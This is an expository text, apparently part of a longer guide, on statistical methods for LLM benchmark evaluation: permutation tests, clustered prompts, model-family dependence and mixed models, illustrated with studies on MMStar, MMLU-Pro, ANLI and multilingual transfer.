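### Adding covariates with the Freedman-Lane procedure

Researchers often want to test a factor while allowing for other variables, called covariates. For example, repairs in *FDE-Bench* might be easier than new configurations because they involve different platforms. A regression can include both the kind of task and the platform, but shuffling the factor is then a problem because it also removes the factor's correlation with the covariates.

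That correlation makes the factor's effect harder to estimate. If a factor and a covariate have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the factor's slope is 1/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67 times as large as it would be without the correlation. Shuffling the factor removes the correlation, so the reference distribution of slopes is 60 percent as wide as it should be. A test that compares slopes would then reject about 24 percent of true null hypotheses at the 0.05 threshold.

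The statisticians David Freedman and David Lane proposed a solution in 1983 that leaves the factor and covariates in place and shuffles the residuals, the part of the scores that the covariates don't explain. It follows the same steps as the wild cluster bootstrap, except that it shuffles residuals among items instead of reversing their signs. The researcher fits the regression without the factor, shuffles its residuals and adds them back to the fitted scores. The resulting artificial scores depend on the covariates but not on the factor. Refitting the full regression to many such sets of scores gives the reference distribution for the factor's t-statistic, and the p-value is again (b + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

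When items are clustered, residuals have to be shuffled by the same rule as anything else. In the repair example, the researcher could include a separate intercept for each family and shuffle residuals only within families. If the factor is constant within clusters, each cluster's residuals have to move together, which is straightforward only when the clusters are the same size.

The procedure is approximate because the residuals come from estimated covariate effects rather than the true ones. This matters most when there are many covariates and few items. The artificial scores are also no longer 0 or 1, so the method suits linear regression better than logistic regression.

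### When chance alone produces 17 percent

In the model comparisons above, the statistic averages zero if the null hypothesis is true. Many other statistics do not, and shuffling is a simple way to find their baseline. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) used shuffling to audit MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. MMStar's creators chose the questions so that models would need the image to answer them.

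The audit ran three models on MMStar twice, once with the images and once without. On each of 303 questions (20.2 percent), the models' average accuracy was the same in both runs. With three models, the average accuracy on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two runs will often match by coincidence. The matches are therefore weak evidence that the images were useless for a fifth of the benchmark.

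To estimate how often the two accuracies would match by chance, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results across questions, so that each question's result with the image was paired with a random question's result without it. In 999 shuffles, the accuracies matched on 17.0 percent of questions on average. The observed rate of 20.2 percent is 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about 48 questions. No shuffle reached 20.2 percent, so p = 1/1,000.

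Every shuffle moved the results of all three models together, because the models tend to get the same questions right and this affects how often the accuracies match. Suppose each model answers 30 percent of the questions correctly without the image. With the image, suppose none of the three is right on 20 percent of questions, one on 15 percent, two on 20 percent and all three on 45 percent. If the models always succeed together without the image, the chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 27.5 percent. If their successes are independent, it is 18.5 percent. Shuffling each model separately would give the lower baseline and could produce an excess of nine points even when there is no real excess.

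The baseline also depends on the choice of models:

| Models included | Excess (points) | Average after shuffling | Observed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano | 3.2 | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano | 3.7 | 24.1% | 27.9% |
| InternVL3-8B and gpt-5-nano | 3.6 | 21.9% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B | 7.7 | 26.7% | 34.4% |

The observed share varies by 14.2 points, while the excess varies by only 4.6 points. All four p-values are 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 shuffles, so they cannot show which excess has the strongest evidence.

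Rejecting this null hypothesis does not show that the text was enough to answer the extra questions, because the shuffle removes every link between the two runs, including the difficulty of the questions. A confusing question or a wrong answer key can make models fail both with and without the image, which counts as a match. All three models were wrong in both runs on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore claim only that the image did not improve average accuracy on these questions.

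They also repeated the shuffle within each of MMStar's six subject categories, so that differences in difficulty between categories could not contribute to the excess. The excess was 6.6 points in mathematics and 7.5 in science and technology, while coarse perception had 1.7 points fewer matches than expected. This fits the idea that models sometimes use knowledge in place of the image, but it could also come from mathematics and science questions that are too hard with or without the image.

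### Unequal variances and unequal families

Permutation tests require fewer assumptions than most tests, but they do require exchangeability. Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal averages, so a test can reject it because the groups differ in some other way.

Suppose 20 task families use a new format and 80 use the old one. The two formats have the same average success rate, but family averages have twice the standard deviation in the new format. Shuffling the format labels across families mixes the two variances, which makes the reference distribution too narrow. The true standard error is about 1.46 times the one implied by the shuffles, so the test rejects about 18 percent of the time instead of 5. If the larger group has the higher variance instead, the test rejects only about 0.4 percent of the time and misses many real effects. The usual remedy is to divide the difference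 by a standard error that allows each group its own variance, and to recompute this t-statistic for every shuffle. The false positive rate then approaches 5 percent as the number of families grows.

Families of different sizes can cause the same problem, because an average over three tasks usually varies more than an average over 18. If a factor occurs mainly in small families, shuffling it into large ones changes the variance of the statistic. Shuffling only among families of similar size avoids this but leaves fewer arrangements.

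A sign-flip test works with families of any size, as long as each family's total difference is equally likely to be any given amount above or below zero. In *FDE-Bench*, the uneven sizes reduce precision only slightly. Even if all results within a family were identical, the 14 families would give about as much precision as 12 families of equal size.

The symmetry condition can fail even when two models are equally good on average. Suppose the second model leads by one task in 95 percent of possible families, and the first leads by 19 tasks in the other 5 percent. The average difference is zero. But a sample of 14 families has a 49 percent chance of containing none of the rare ones, in which case the second model leads in all 14 and p = 2/16,384. This example is extreme, but smaller imbalances are plausible when one model is much better on a few rare families.

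Differences in how the models were run can also break exchangeability. Ding and colleagues ran some attempts on a laptop and others on a shared server. Two of their reference checks failed when memory was short and passed on an idle machine. If one model ran more often on a busy machine, the test would count the resulting failures as a difference between the models.

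## Similar prompts that nobody has sorted into groups

The tests so far relied on clusters that came with the data, such as the 14 task families of *FDE-Bench*. Most benchmarks don't come with clusters, although their prompts overlap in content. A researcher must then check whether similar prompts get similar scores and, if so, decide which prompts to group together.

### Describing a prompt by its scores

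Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, put the scores of many models in a table with one row per prompt and one column per model, and called two prompts similar if their rows were similar. They did this for four benchmarks, using models from 2023 and earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The task in ANLI (1,200 prompts) is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and in HellaSwag (1,005) it is to predict how an event is likely to continue. CommonsenseQA (1,221) consists of everyday questions, and CNN/Daily Mail (1,150) contains news articles to summarise.

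To test whether the similarity exceeded chance, Siska and colleagues shuffled each model's column of results separately. This preserves every model's average score but breaks any link between the models' results. On ANLI and CommonsenseQA, the 95th percentile of similarity between pairs of prompts was higher than the shuffles could explain (p = 0.0009). On HellaSwag, the same was true of the 75th percentile. The average similarity, measured as the share of models with the same result on both prompts, gave p-values between 0.52 and 0.60. But this average could not have detected a link between the models' results, because shuffling a column doesn't change it. A model with accuracy a has the same result on about a² + (1 − a)² of all pairs, whatever the order of its results.

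The significant results don't establish that the prompts are dependent either, because differences in difficulty are enough to reject this null hypothesis. Suppose every model solves 90 percent of easy prompts and 30 percent of hard ones, and an independent coin toss decides whether each prompt is easy or hard. Two easy prompts have the same result for 82 percent of models, two hard ones for 58 percent, and an easy and a hard one for 34 percent. After shuffling, we expect 52 percent for every pair. The test would find far too many similar pairs, although the prompts are independent and the naive standard error of a model's average is correct.

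Siska and colleagues also grouped prompts with similar rows and changed their weights. One version kept only the most central prompt in each cluster, another gave more weight to prompts far from the centre, and a third gave more weight to prompts close to it. These changes moved some models by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. When the researchers drew 100,000 sets of random weights instead, accuracy changed by up to 10 percent on three benchmarks and up to 3 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the draws.

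The random weights are equivalent to a bootstrap for independent prompts. With 1,200 prompts and an accuracy of 70 percent, the weighted accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the lowest and highest of 100,000 draws should be nearly 12 points apart even if no two prompts are related. Two models that swap places in half the draws are practically tied. The rank changes from keeping one prompt per cluster are harder to interpret, because this also makes the benchmark smaller. A random subset of the same size would reorder closely matched models too.

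### 719,400 pairs from 1,200 prompts

It is more useful to ask whether prompts with similar content get similar scores. Siska and colleagues measured content with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression across pairs of prompts can then relate similarity in content to similarity in scores.

The difficulty is that n prompts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. ANLI's 1,200 prompts make 719,400, but they still contain only 1,200 prompts' worth of evidence. Each pair shares a member with 2(n − 2) others, in this case 2,396. If two pairs that share a prompt have a correlation of c, the design effect for an average over all pairs is

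1 + 2(n − 2)c

With c = 0.1, the design effect is about 241, so the 719,400 pairs give the precision of about 3,000 independent ones. For a slope, c is the product of the factor's correlation and the errors' correlation, as in Moulton's formula. Both correlations are likely to be positive, because a prompt with unusual vocabulary differs in content from nearly all others, and a prompt that every model fails has scores unlike those of most others. If both are 0.2, the design effect is about 97, and a naive z of 10 shrinks to about 1.

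To avoid this, Siska and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each prompt, using only the pairs that include it. Within one regression, the shared prompt is constant and every other prompt appears once. The regressions still overlap, because the pair of prompts A and B appears in both A's regression and B's. Finally, they compared all the slopes from the real data with those from shuffled data as if the slopes were independent. The p-values were below 0.00002 for every distribution shown, including those for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, where they saw no strong evidence of a relationship.

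They found a significant relationship between content and scores only for CNN/Daily Mail, where articles about the economy or global warming, for example, had similar scores. For ANLI, the content of the prompts did not explain the scores. But ANLI also includes a person's explanation of why a model got an item wrong, and items with similar explanations had similar scores. One of these items is about a tennis match and another is about an ice hockey season, but both explanations mention a failure at simple arithmetic. An embedding of the prompts could easily miss this connection, so clusters based on prompt text alone may leave out some of the dependence.

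### Shuffling prompts instead of pairs

The Mantel test is a permutation test for this kind of question. The biostatistician Nathan Mantel published it in 1967 as a way to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity in content and the similarity in scores for every pair of prompts, and correlate the two across all pairs.
2. Shuffle the rows of scores among the prompts, so that each prompt receives another prompt's complete row.
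3. Recompute the similarities in scores and the correlation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones.

Shuffling whole prompts moves all 1,199 similarities of a prompt together, so a prompt with unusual scores remains unusual in every pair it belongs to. If a researcher shuffled the 719,400 pairs separately, the reference distribution would be too narrow by the square root of the design effect. Keeping each row intact also preserves differences in difficulty, which shuffling columns would remove. If scores have nothing to do with content and the prompts are otherwise exchangeable, any row could have belonged to any prompt, so the test is valid.

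The Mantel test gives too many false positives when both variables are autocorrelated for separate reasons. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly from place to place on a map. With 50 locations and the strongest autocorrelation they tried, tests at the 0.05 threshold rejected between 25 and 40 percent of true null hypotheses. With 200 locations the rate reached 55 percent, so more data made the problem worse. The rate was 27.5 percent in a more realistic simulation, which paired the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon with an unrelated simulated variable that had the same autocorrelation as infections with a parasitic worm.

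This happens because nearby places resemble each other in both variables. Two smooth variables often rise and fall together over large areas by chance, so they can correlate without being connected. Shuffling one of them removes its smoothness, which makes it much less likely to match the other. The shuffled correlations are therefore too close to zero. Guillot and Rousset say, in effect, that the test rejects the absence of spatial structure rather than the independence of the two variables.

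In a benchmark, similarity of content takes the place of distance on the map. Suppose a researcher asks whether prompts of similar length get similar scores. Prompts about the same subject may be similar in both length and difficulty, even if length has no effect on difficulty. A Mantel test of length against scores would then produce too many false positives. A common remedy is the partial Mantel test, which first removes the linear effect of a third set of similarities, in this case content. Guillot and Rousset found that it was almost as unreliable as the simple test, because a linear adjustment removes little of such irregular variation. It worked only when the structure consisted of a linear trend.

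They recommend a mixed model whose errors are correlated between nearby observations. For data on a regular grid, the alternative is to shift one variable as a whole so that it stays smooth. Prompts don't form a grid, so the remaining options are the mixed model or dividing the prompts into clusters.

### Clusters from embeddings

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, form clusters from embeddings and use the scores to help decide how many there are. They first tested whether the prompts in 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks were clustered, using the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distance from random points to the nearest prompt with the distance from prompts to their nearest neighbours. Evenly scattered prompts give about 0.5, and the benchmarks ranged from 0.61 (requests for copyrighted text) to 0.90 (world history questions).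 Almost any collection of texts would probably exceed 0.5, because embeddings of real texts fill only a small part of the space from which the random points are drawn. The statistic also does not use the scores.

Their hierarchical Bayesian model then estimates the overall score by repeating these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
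2. Merge the most similar prompts until S clusters remain.
3. Draw one success probability for each cluster from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures.
4. Average the S probabilities, giving each cluster equal weight.
5. Weight the result by the probability that S clusters of this kind would produce the observed scores.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the model on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. Two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. The mean absolute error was 4 to 73 percent lower than with methods that ignore clusters. The inferred clusters contained an average of 1.3 to 5.6 prompts each.

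The errors are for predictions on prompts left out of the fitting. A method without clusters predicts much the same success rate for every new prompt, while the clustered model can use the results of similar ones. Llewellyn and colleagues also spread each human-labelled group of related prompts across all parts of the data, so a left-out prompt usually had close relatives among the prompts used for fitting. Nguyen and Fithian's check on METR's tasks instead left out whole families. The gains are good evidence that similar attacks succeed at similar rates, but they do not show that the benchmark's overall score is more accurate.

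The starting distribution for S is also fairly narrow. For 64 prompts, before any scores are considered, it puts about 95 percent of its probability between 22 and 44 clusters, or roughly 1.5 to 3 prompts per cluster. The largest ratio, 5.6, is in the tail of this distribution. Even for the smallest set, with 36 prompts, only about ten of the 10,000 draws would have seven or fewer clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues found that the overall scores changed little under other broad starting distributions.

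A more serious limitation is that the intervals became narrower, although dependence should normally widen them. For Mamba and a set of attacks that try to make a model print control codes for computer terminals, the naive 95 percent interval for the success rate was 22 to 40 percent, and the clustered one was 24 to 28 percent. The statistical model averages the success probabilities of the clusters in this benchmark. Its interval therefore includes the randomness of the responses but not the chance that another benchmark would contain other clusters, so it suits a claim about these particular attacks. If 30 clusters had success rates with a standard deviation of 35 points, the interval for attacks of this kind in general would be about ±13 points.

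The estimates themselves depend on the clusters because each cluster has equal weight. In the same set of attacks:

| Prompts grouped by | Success rate against Mamba | Success rate against Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 31% | 21% |
| Embeddings | 26% | 24% |
| Shared words | 25% | 24% |
| People's judgement | 20% | 23% |

Mamba looks much more vulnerable when the prompts are not grouped and slightly less vulnerable when they are grouped by human labels. The two results are averages over different things, as with METR's choice between weighting tasks equally and weighting task families equally. A better standard error would not reconcile them.

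### Five ways to group MMLU-Pro

In a May 2026 analysis, Kotawala studied how much the definition of a cluster matters on MMLU-Pro. The analysis compares neighbouring models in a top ten from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Kotawala counts a comparison as unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than a test would need to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent probability. This is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a z-score of 2.80 instead of 1.96.

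Clustering by subject, with the design effects given earlier (median 1.88, maximum 31.5), raises the number of unresolved comparisons from four to six. Other definitions give other counts:

| Clusters | Number | Unresolved comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 of 9 |
| Random groups | 14 | 4 of 9 |
| Half-subjects | 28 | 5 of 9 |
| Subjects | 14 | 6 of 9 |
| Quartiles of difficulty | 4 | 9 of 9 |

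The random groups are a control and give the naive result, as expected. The other definitions give counts ranging from five to nine, but some definitions are more credible than others.

Kotawala made the half-subjects by splitting each subject into odd and even questions. Questions from different halves of law have as much in common as questions from the same half, but the calculation treats the two halves as independent. Halving the size of the clusters roughly halves the amount by which the design effect exceeds 1. For the fourth and fifth models, this lowers the number of questions required from 13,621 to about 7,100. That is fewer than the 12,032 available, which is why the number of unresolved comparisons drops from six to five.

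The difficulty quartiles have the opposite problem. They come from the ten models' average scores, so the grouping depends on the outcome. Differences between quartiles are also not a source of sampling error, even though the median correlation of 0.019, with about 3,000 questions per quartile, implies a design effect of about 58. Nobody samples quartiles from a larger population, and every new set of questions would again have an easiest quarter and a hardest quarter. Clusters formed from rows of model scores, as in the reweighting by Siska and colleagues, also depend on the outcome.

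That leaves four for a claim about these 14 subjects and six for a claim about academic subjects in general. The figure of six is moderately stable. When Kotawala left out one subject at a time, it fell to five without health, law or psychology and stayed at six for each of the other 11. When Kotawala resampled the subjects with replacement, 55 percent of resamples gave six and 45 percent gave five.

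### Reporting a result that depends on the clusters

A count of unresolved comparisons hides how the individual results change. Two comparisons become unresolved when the subjects are the clusters. The table below converts their published figures into intervals, using a t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom for the clustered ones:

| Models compared | Gap (points) | Naive 95% interval | Interval clustered by subject |
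|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth | 6.6 | 5.7 to 7.5 | 1.2 to 12.0 |
| Fifth and sixth | 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.8 | −0.7 to 4.5 |

The fourth model's lead over the fifth is still significant, with p of about 0.02, but its size is now very uncertain. The fifth model's lead over the sixth could be zero. A researcher can report that the fifth model did better than the sixth on these 14 subjects, but that the data are insufficient to tell whether it would do better on others. Reporting the gap for each subject would be more informative, because Kotawala attributes the large design effects to leads concentrated in particular subjects.

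Reporting one interval for each definition of the clusters works only if the definitions are reasonable and the researcher chose them before seeing the results. Otherwise, the researcher can easily find a grouping that gives the desired answer. Good definitions group prompts by how they were made (their source, template or author) or by their text. Random groups of the same size are a useful check on the calculation. The choice of clusters does not matter if the claim holds under every reasonable definition, but if it holds under only some, the researcher has to state which population it covers.

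Another option is to do without borders altogether. Economists use a version of the clustered formula for geographical data in which the influence of each pair fades with distance, and it carries over to prompts:

variance of the average = (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of (w × u × u′)

Here u and u′ are the residuals of the two prompts, the sum includes each prompt paired with itself, and w falls from 1 for identical prompts to 0 for unrelated ones. The researcher has to choose how quickly w falls, but can plot the standard error for a range of choices and see where it levels off. A very broad definition of similarity is not a safe default, because it can make a result look more certain than the naive test does. If w is 1 for every pair, the sum equals the square of the total of all residuals. That total is always zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

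## Predicting performance across models that are related to each other

In many studies, each observation is an AI model rather than a question. Researchers ask, for example, whether larger models are more accurate, or whether some property of a model's internals predicts its test scores. Models from one developer usually share training data, architecture and training methods, so they resemble each other, much as questions about one passage do. Such a group is called a model family, and a study of 20 models may include only five families.

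### How closely relatives resemble each other

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from eight families. On 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, the question-by-question scores of two models had an average correlation of 0.67 if they belonged to the same family and 0.53 if they did not. Bugaud summarised all the correlations as an effective dimensionality of 2.86:

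effective dimensionality = (number of models)² ÷ (sum of squared correlations over all ordered pairs, including each model with itself)

The result would be 17 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. It was 3.59 and 2.49 on two other benchmarks.

Families explain little of this. Only 15 of the 136 pairs are related, and if those pairs were no more alike than the others, the figure would rise only to about 3.05. Most of the correlation is common to all 17 models, presumably because some questions are hard for all of them. The figure also differs from Kish's effective sample size, which uses the correlations themselves instead of their squares and is about 1.7.

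Neither number measures how much evidence 17 models provide in a regression across models. Difficulty that all models share lowers every score and ends up in the intercept. The amount of evidence depends on whether related models have similar average scores. On VQAv2, about 70 percent of the variance in the 17 published accuracies is between families. For a factor that is constant within families, this implies an effective sample size of about eight models, although the 70 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight families.

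In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found that related models resemble each other in a much simpler task. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, each asking for one member of a category, such as a tree, in a single word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. Models agreed heavily on the most common answers ("oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named), so Parikh scored each pair of models on how often both gave the same uncommon answer, with more weight for rarer answers. Related pairs scored 6.01 points higher on average than other pairs.

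Part of that difference arises because related models avoid the most common answer to a similar degree. Parikh therefore replaced each answer with a random one of similar popularity, which gave a difference of 2.66 points. None of 1,000 such replacements gave a difference as large as 6.01 points. No single pair among the 5,460 was distinguishable from chance, so the resemblance was detectable only when Parikh pooled pairs by family.

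A developer's name only partly predicts which cluster a model belongs to. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with 43 expected by chance. The other 37 were closest to a model from another family.

### Four measures of what languages share

A model that learns a task in English can often perform it in other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. One explanation is that the model represents the same content in similar ways in every language. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested whether four measures of this sharing predict transfer:

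- Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) is high when the nearest neighbours of a word or word fragment, in the model's internal space, often come from other languages.
- Average Neuron-Wise Correlation (ANC) is high when individual neurons respond similarly to a sentence and its translation.
- GMM dominance is the share of word fragments that fit a statistical description of another language better than that of their own.
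- Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) is high when sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in another.

The study covered 21 models, five each from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3. OPT's training text was almost entirely English. Holmström and colleagues trained each model on English examples of five tasks, tested it in up to nine other languages, and averaged the results into a transfer score. They computed the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, between each measure and the transfer score.

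Each correlation was tested by shuffling the transfer scores 10,000 times in two ways. The free shuffle moves scores among all 21 models, while the within-family shuffle moves them only among the five models in each family. SmolLM3 is the only model from its family, so its score stays in place in the within-family shuffle.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Naive p | Free shuffle p | Within-family p |
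|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | < 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | < 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.556 | 0.558 | 0.931 |

The free shuffle agrees with the naive test because both treat the 21 models as unrelated. It also cannot separate ILO from ANC, since 0.0001 is the lowest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give.

A within-family shuffle leaves every family's set of scores intact, so the shuffled correlations stay high if families with high values of the measure also transfer well. For ANC, 40.5 percent of these shuffles gave a correlation of at least 0.84, so differences between families are enough to produce ANC's correlation. For ILO, only 1.4 percent of shuffles reached 0.90. Holmström and colleagues conclude that ILO is the only measure still linked to transfer after their controls, and they recommend it. However,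 they tested four measures, and a strict correction for this would raise ILO's p-value from 0.014 to 0.056.

### What five models per family can show

ANC fails within families, so its correlation mainly reflects differences between developers. A family trained on more multilingual text may have both a higher ANC and better transfer, without one causing the other. The sample size for comparing families is five, not the 21 models. Five families can be ranked in 120 ways, so even if ANC ranked them all correctly, a one-sided p-value could not be below 1/120, or about 0.008. Both ILO and ANC had significant results on all five tasks, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because the same models were tested on every task.

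The failure does not show that ANC is useless within a family. The correlations for each family are mostly positive:

| Measure | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| ANC | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.48 |
| GMM dominance | 0.60 | −0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| CKA | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

With four families of five models each, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a within-family correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.58 or higher. It would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 70 percent of the time.

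The p-values also depend on the choice of statistic. Holmström and colleagues used the correlation across all 21 models, which gives more weight to families whose models are far apart in the overall ranking. If we instead shuffle within families and average the four within-family correlations, the one-sided p-value is 0.002 for ILO and 0.03 for ANC. Choosing this statistic after seeing the results would be poor practice, but the change in ANC's p-value from 0.405 to 0.03 shows how little we can conclude from the data. ILO also has the stronger record in only two families, Qwen3 and XGLM, which is weak evidence that it is the better measure.

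Passing a within-family test is limited evidence, because the test controls only for what models in a family share. The models within each of these families differ mainly in size. The transfer scores of the five Qwen3 models, calculated from the published scores for each language, rise in exact order of size, so parameter count predicts transfer in that family as well as ILO does. Holmström and colleagues adjusted for size in a separate analysis of all 21 models, and ILO's correlation fell only to 0.84. But no test in the study controlled for both size and family.

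Parikh's census shows how a factor that varies within families, in this case model size, can confound a result. Across 58 models from six developers, newer models gave more conventional answers (within-family rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). But developers release small and large models in a mixed order. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large with large, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42).

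Comparing languages within a single model avoids both problems because developer and size are constant. Holmström and colleagues did this for nine languages in each of the 21 models. The median rank correlation with transfer was 0.68 for ILO and 0.77 for a version of ANC that compares each language with English. Each correlation was positive in 20 of the 21 models. ANC therefore performs well in the comparison that controls for the most factors.

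These results have p-values below 0.001, which are probably too small. The same nine languages appear in every model, and all of the models are likely to do well on a language that resembles English. Shuffling the languages separately for each model removes this dependence, so it would be safer to draw one new order of the nine languages and apply it to all 21 models.

### Random intercepts and clustered errors

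In that comparison, each score belongs to both a model and a language, and these groupings are crossed, meaning that neither fits inside the other. A mixed model can handle several groupings by adding a random effect for each. A random intercept gives each group its own deviation from the average, and the mixed model treats these deviations as draws from a normal distribution whose variance it estimates.

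This is closely related to a clustered standard error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, derives the connection. Suppose the score of a question in cluster c is

score = average + u_c + error

where u_c has variance τ² and the errors are independent. Two questions in the same cluster share u_c and nothing else, so their covariance is τ². A cluster of size n_c has n_c(n_c − 1) ordered pairs of different questions, which adds

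sum over clusters of n_c(n_c − 1)τ² ÷ n²

to the variance of the average. The clustered formula estimates the same quantity from products of residuals. The two methods agree on average if every pair of questions in a cluster has the same correlation. If some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, the clustered formula takes this into account, while the mixed model uses one τ² for all of them.

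Mandujano Reyes also applied mixed models to six language models that answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. With a random intercept for the subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, close to the value for models that answered separate sets of questions. Adding an intercept for each question cancels the question's difficulty out of the comparison, which lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, almost the same as in a paired test (1.28).

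The paper claims that this mixed model also reproduces the clustered standard error for a difference between two models. That is true only when the differences are unrelated within subjects. A subject's intercept is the same for all six models, so it also cancels out of the difference, and the calculation treats the 1,497 differences as independent. If one model is better at law and another at physics, the standard error is too small. With the median design effect of 1.88 that Kotawala reports for other pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, it would be about 1.4 times too small. Fixing this requires a random slope, which lets the difference between models vary by subject.

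### When the effect varies between groups

A random slope gives each group its own effect of the factor. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the underlying argument in 1973 about experiments with words. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example of two researchers who tested the same hypothesis, each using 20 words. Their results were both significant but contradicted each other. Each had treated the 20 words as the whole language, when another sample could easily behave differently.

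A random intercept for each word would not solve this problem if the factor varies within words, as when people read the same word under two conditions. The intercept accounts for some words being harder than others, but the estimated effect changes from one sample of words to the next because the condition affects some words more than others. Without a random slope, the calculation leaves out this variation, so more observations per group shrink the reported standard error towards zero even though the true one stops falling, as it did in the gender study with its 22 roles.

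In 2013, the psychologist Dale Barr and colleagues recommended that tests of a hypothesis include every random slope that the design allows. Critics replied that these maximal models can lose power and often fail to converge, which means the software cannot find stable estimates. Both problems are worst when there are few groups. With six families, a test that gives each family its own slope needs a t-statistic of about 2.57 instead of 1.96, so it loses power if the slopes are all the same.

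Even a simple mixed model can fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of a simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted random intercepts to weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, and the software estimated the intercepts' variances as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression. Applying the clustered formula directly to the revised simulations gave standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones.

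### Does size explain accuracy on exam questions?

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed model to test whether larger models are more accurate and whether size reduces the disadvantage of languages other than English. The benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, each with an English translation. The analysis covers only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics questions, and only models with published parameter counts.

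Their regression is

log odds of a correct answer = β0 + family intercept + language intercept + question intercept + (β1 + family slope) × size + β2 × original + β3 × original × size

Size is the logarithm of the parameter count, measured from its average. "Original" is 1 if the model saw the question in its original language and 0 if it saw the translation. The random effects have separate purposes:

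- The family intercept allows one developer's models to be better than another's at the same size.
- The family slope allows accuracy to rise faster with size in some families than in others.
- The language intercept allows the exams collected in one language to be harder than those in another.
- The question intercept accounts for each question's own difficulty, which all models face in both versions.

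Romanou and colleagues fitted the regression with and without question intercepts. The brackets contain 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals:

| Coefficient | With question intercepts | Without question intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| β1, size | 0.43 (0.14 to 0.73) | 0.34 (0.06 to 0.62) |
| β2, original language | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.14) | −0.29 (−0.52 to −0.06) |
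| β3, original language × size | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.45) | 0.06 (−0.27 to 0.38) |

The coefficients in the middle column are about 1.3 times larger because they describe the change in odds for a single question, not for a mixture of easy and hard ones. If the logarithms are natural, which fits the published accuracies, then in that column each doubling of size raises the odds of a correct answer by about 35 percent.

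The effect of size differs considerably between families. The estimated slopes are 0.08 for Apertus, 0.28 for Aya Expanse, 0.32 for Qwen, 0.34 for Llama, 0.42 for Mistral and 0.57 for Gemma. Treating these six slopes as the sample gives an average of 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.50. This is fairly good evidence that size helps, although four of the six slopes come from just two models each. A regression with one common slope would give a much narrower interval that describes only these families.

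The formula has no random slope for the original language, even though its effect varies between models. Accuracy was 17.2 points lower in the original language than in English for Mistral-7B, but only 4.0 points lower for Gemma 3-27B. The formula also has no intercept for each model, so it treats a model's answers as independent after adjusting for size and family.

Both omissions should make the intervals too narrow, but the published intervals are wider than the formula implies. The benchmark has about 49,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology alone, so the formula as written should give an interval for β2 of about ±0.01 instead of the published ±0.24. The extra width may come from the approximate fitting method or from random effects missing from the published formula. The published width is realistic, perhaps by coincidence, since treating the gap in each of the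 six families as one observation gives an interval of about ±0.17. All 19 open-weight models in the main results did worse in the original language on these questions, so the disadvantage is not in doubt.

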